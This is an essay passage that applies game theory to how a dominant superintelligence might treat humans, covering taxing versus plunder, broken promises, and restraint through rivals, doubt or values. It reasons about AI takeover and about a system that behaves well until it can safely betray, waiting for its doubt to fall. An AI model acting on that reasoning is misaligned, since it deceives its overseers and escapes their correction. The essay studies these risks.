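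This is the grim-trigger condition, with the tax as the reward for cooperating, the first year's plunder as the temptation, and the later yield as the punishment payoff. But here the superintelligence loses income because plundered people produce less, so nobody has to decide to punish it.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a system that could run for a million years might still care mostly about what happens this year. It might also expect another system to displace it, which would shorten its time horizon, just as expecting a coup shortens a dictator's.

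Thompson suggests a different way to protect people from a superintelligence that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce only what they need to live, leaving little to steal, and the superintelligence might then pay in advance for goods they had not yet made. If trading with them is worth 5 to it and ignoring them is worth 4, it will pay as long as it values the delayed goods at 80% or more of immediate ones.

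In the model, the superintelligence can't take its payment back after people have delivered the goods. An agent that could seize anything could do this, unless people had already consumed the payment, as they might with food. It could also threaten to hurt anyone who refused to work.

Even if a superintelligence chose to tax people, those people might not live well. Thompson compares it to a rational slave-owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that these increased output. That gives it a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but no reason to care for someone too old or ill to work. A patient ruler might also keep people from learning or building anything that could help them resist.

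### When people are no longer worth taxing

In Thompson's condition, *s* has the same effect as the punishment payoff. With S at 10 and T at 6, the threshold is 0.5 when *s* is 2, 0.67 when *s* is 4, and 0.8 when *s* is 5. Once *s* reaches 6, the superintelligence gains 4 in the first year by plundering and loses nothing in later years, so plunder is better at every discount factor.

The yield after plunder could be that high if land and energy produced more without people. Suppose a farm supports a family that pays 6 a year in tax, and machines powered by solar panels on the same land would produce 7. The superintelligence would gain by replacing the family, and it would gain more the more it cared about the future.

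Thompson replies that a superintelligence would still value human labour even if it were better than people at everything. Its computing power might be so useful for designing machines that it would gain more by leaving zinc production to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. Comparative advantage explains why a superintelligence might want people to do some of the work, but not why it would let them keep land and energy that machines could use better.

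Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect people to become useless to a superintelligence. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people are almost never the most efficient means to a goal. They point out that a person and a chess program together play better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied advice, it could build many different AI systems instead of asking people.

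A weak agent can still be useful to a stronger one, though. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. An AI system could explain to people what it wanted. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 worth of food a day. Even a creature with no skills may be worth paying to move out of the way if the alternative is a fight.

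Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do eventually, though perhaps not as soon as they become powerful. People might therefore remain useful for a while to a system they could no longer control. A patient system would consider both the period when people were useful and the period afterward, and could tax people until they were no longer worth the resources they used.

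Thompson also considers a superintelligence that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could offer to pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if it had no use for anything they owned or made.

### Promises to a superintelligence

People might try to make a deal with an AI system before it becomes dominant, allowing it to grow more powerful in exchange for a promise to use a share of its later resources for their benefit. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI would break such a promise because it probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake, and because nobody could punish it.

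They see the human sense of honour as a shortcut that natural selection happened to find, and doubt that training would give an AI system the same one. If training did produce some attachment to promises, they expect it to take a strange form in a superintelligence, which probably wouldn't satisfy it by helping people flourish. They say weaker systems may well keep their agreements, especially if their makers have trained them to talk like honourable people, but a superintelligence might regard a promise made by an earlier version of itself much as an adult regards a promise made at age four.

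Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI system could bind itself, people couldn't tell whether it had. They compare people to a buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones. If a working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is more than 80%. A salesman's promises don't raise that chance, because dishonest salesmen make the same promises.

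Agents that can inspect each other have another way to cooperate. In 2014, the institute published research on programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. One, called FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even if they are written in different programming languages. Their cooperation doesn't depend on patience, because there is no later round.

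Two superintelligences might use a more sophisticated version of this method, but people can't yet read an AI system's mind well enough for it to work. They would have to check whether the system was sincere now and also predict what it would want after becoming much more capable.

This argument is strongest against relying on promises. It affects Thompson's theory less, because a ruler that profits from taxing people needs no promise to keep taxing them. But Thompson also suggests that a superintelligence might limit its own taxes so that people would invest more, which would work only if people believed the limit would last.

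Yudkowsky and Soares describe gaining supremacy as the last round of a repeated game. Their main example is the European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. They acknowledge that Europeans mostly kept some of the treaties, and that many rulers have generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. These cases show that dominant people sometimes still act with restraint, but not whether an AI system would share their motives for doing so.

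### What else might restrain a dominant agent

Rivals, onlookers and doubt about its own strength can deter an agent only if it cares about later losses, but its values can restrain it whatever its discount factor.

In another version of Thompson's model, there are several superintelligences, and people can move between their territories. The yield after plunder, *s*, is what a superintelligence still collects after it has plundered its people and many of them have left. The condition for restraint is otherwise the same, so this protection also requires the superintelligence to be patient. The protection fails if people can't leave or if the superintelligences agree not to compete for them.

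The rivals might also fight for control, and a longer future can make this more likely. Or they might inspect one another and reach an agreement that leaves people out. Weaker people are safer if at least one of the stronger parties gains by taking their side, as in Hume's example of women breaking up an alliance of men.

A dominant agent may later have to deal with others who saw how it treated weaker agents. Suppose Rose no longer needs Bill, so that P is 3, but her other customers would trade less with her if she cheated him. If she lost 2 points in each later round as a result, the threshold would return to 0.5, because the lost trade would replace the punishment that Bill could no longer impose.

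For this to happen, they have to learn about the betrayal and treat it as a warning about their own dealings with her. They may not, since someone who cheats only the powerless can be reliable with everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares note that any harm to the European powers' reputation evidently wasn't enough to make them keep their treaties.

**Doubt.** An agent may be unsure whether it is really dominant. Suppose Rose believes that Bill can't respond, in which case she can take 5 points in every round instead of the 3 she gets by cooperating. But there is a probability *q* that she is wrong and that Bill has allies who will reduce her payoff to −95 in every later round. She gains 2 points in the first round. In each later round, her expected payoff is 5 − 100*q*. Cooperating is at least as good when

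δ ≥ 0.02/q.

A 10% doubt restrains her if her δ is at least 0.2, and a 4% doubt restrains her if her δ is at least 0.5. If the doubt is 2% or less, she won't be restrained however patient she is, because a successful takeover would also gain her 2 points in every later round.

Patience also makes it easier to wait for a safer time to betray. If Rose has a 10% doubt now and expects it to fall to 1% in ten rounds, she can cooperate until then and take over afterwards. Her doubt would only have delayed the betrayal. To restrain her permanently, others would have to keep her uncertain, for example by developing defences she couldn't observe.

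**Values.** Even a dominant Rose will treat Bill fairly at any discount factor if she values each of his points at least two-thirds as much as one of her own. This is the same threshold as in a single prisoner's dilemma. She doesn't have to expect anything in return or doubt her own strength.

Much weaker concern can be enough when helping takes few resources. If a dominant agent could keep someone alive by giving up 1 unit of its resources, and that person's life was worth 1,000 units to them, the agent would only have to value their units at a thousandth of its own. But such weak concern wouldn't stop it from taking things it valued nearly as much as they did. A firm commitment to fair dealing could protect people in those cases too.

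Some people do help those who have no power over them, as the students did when they gave money to strangers in dictator games. Hume's example of the Europeans shows that such concern can fail when the temptation is large. People would also have to judge an AI system's values while it was still weak enough to correct. Good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of good values, because a patient system that cared nothing for people could behave just as well until it no longer needed to.
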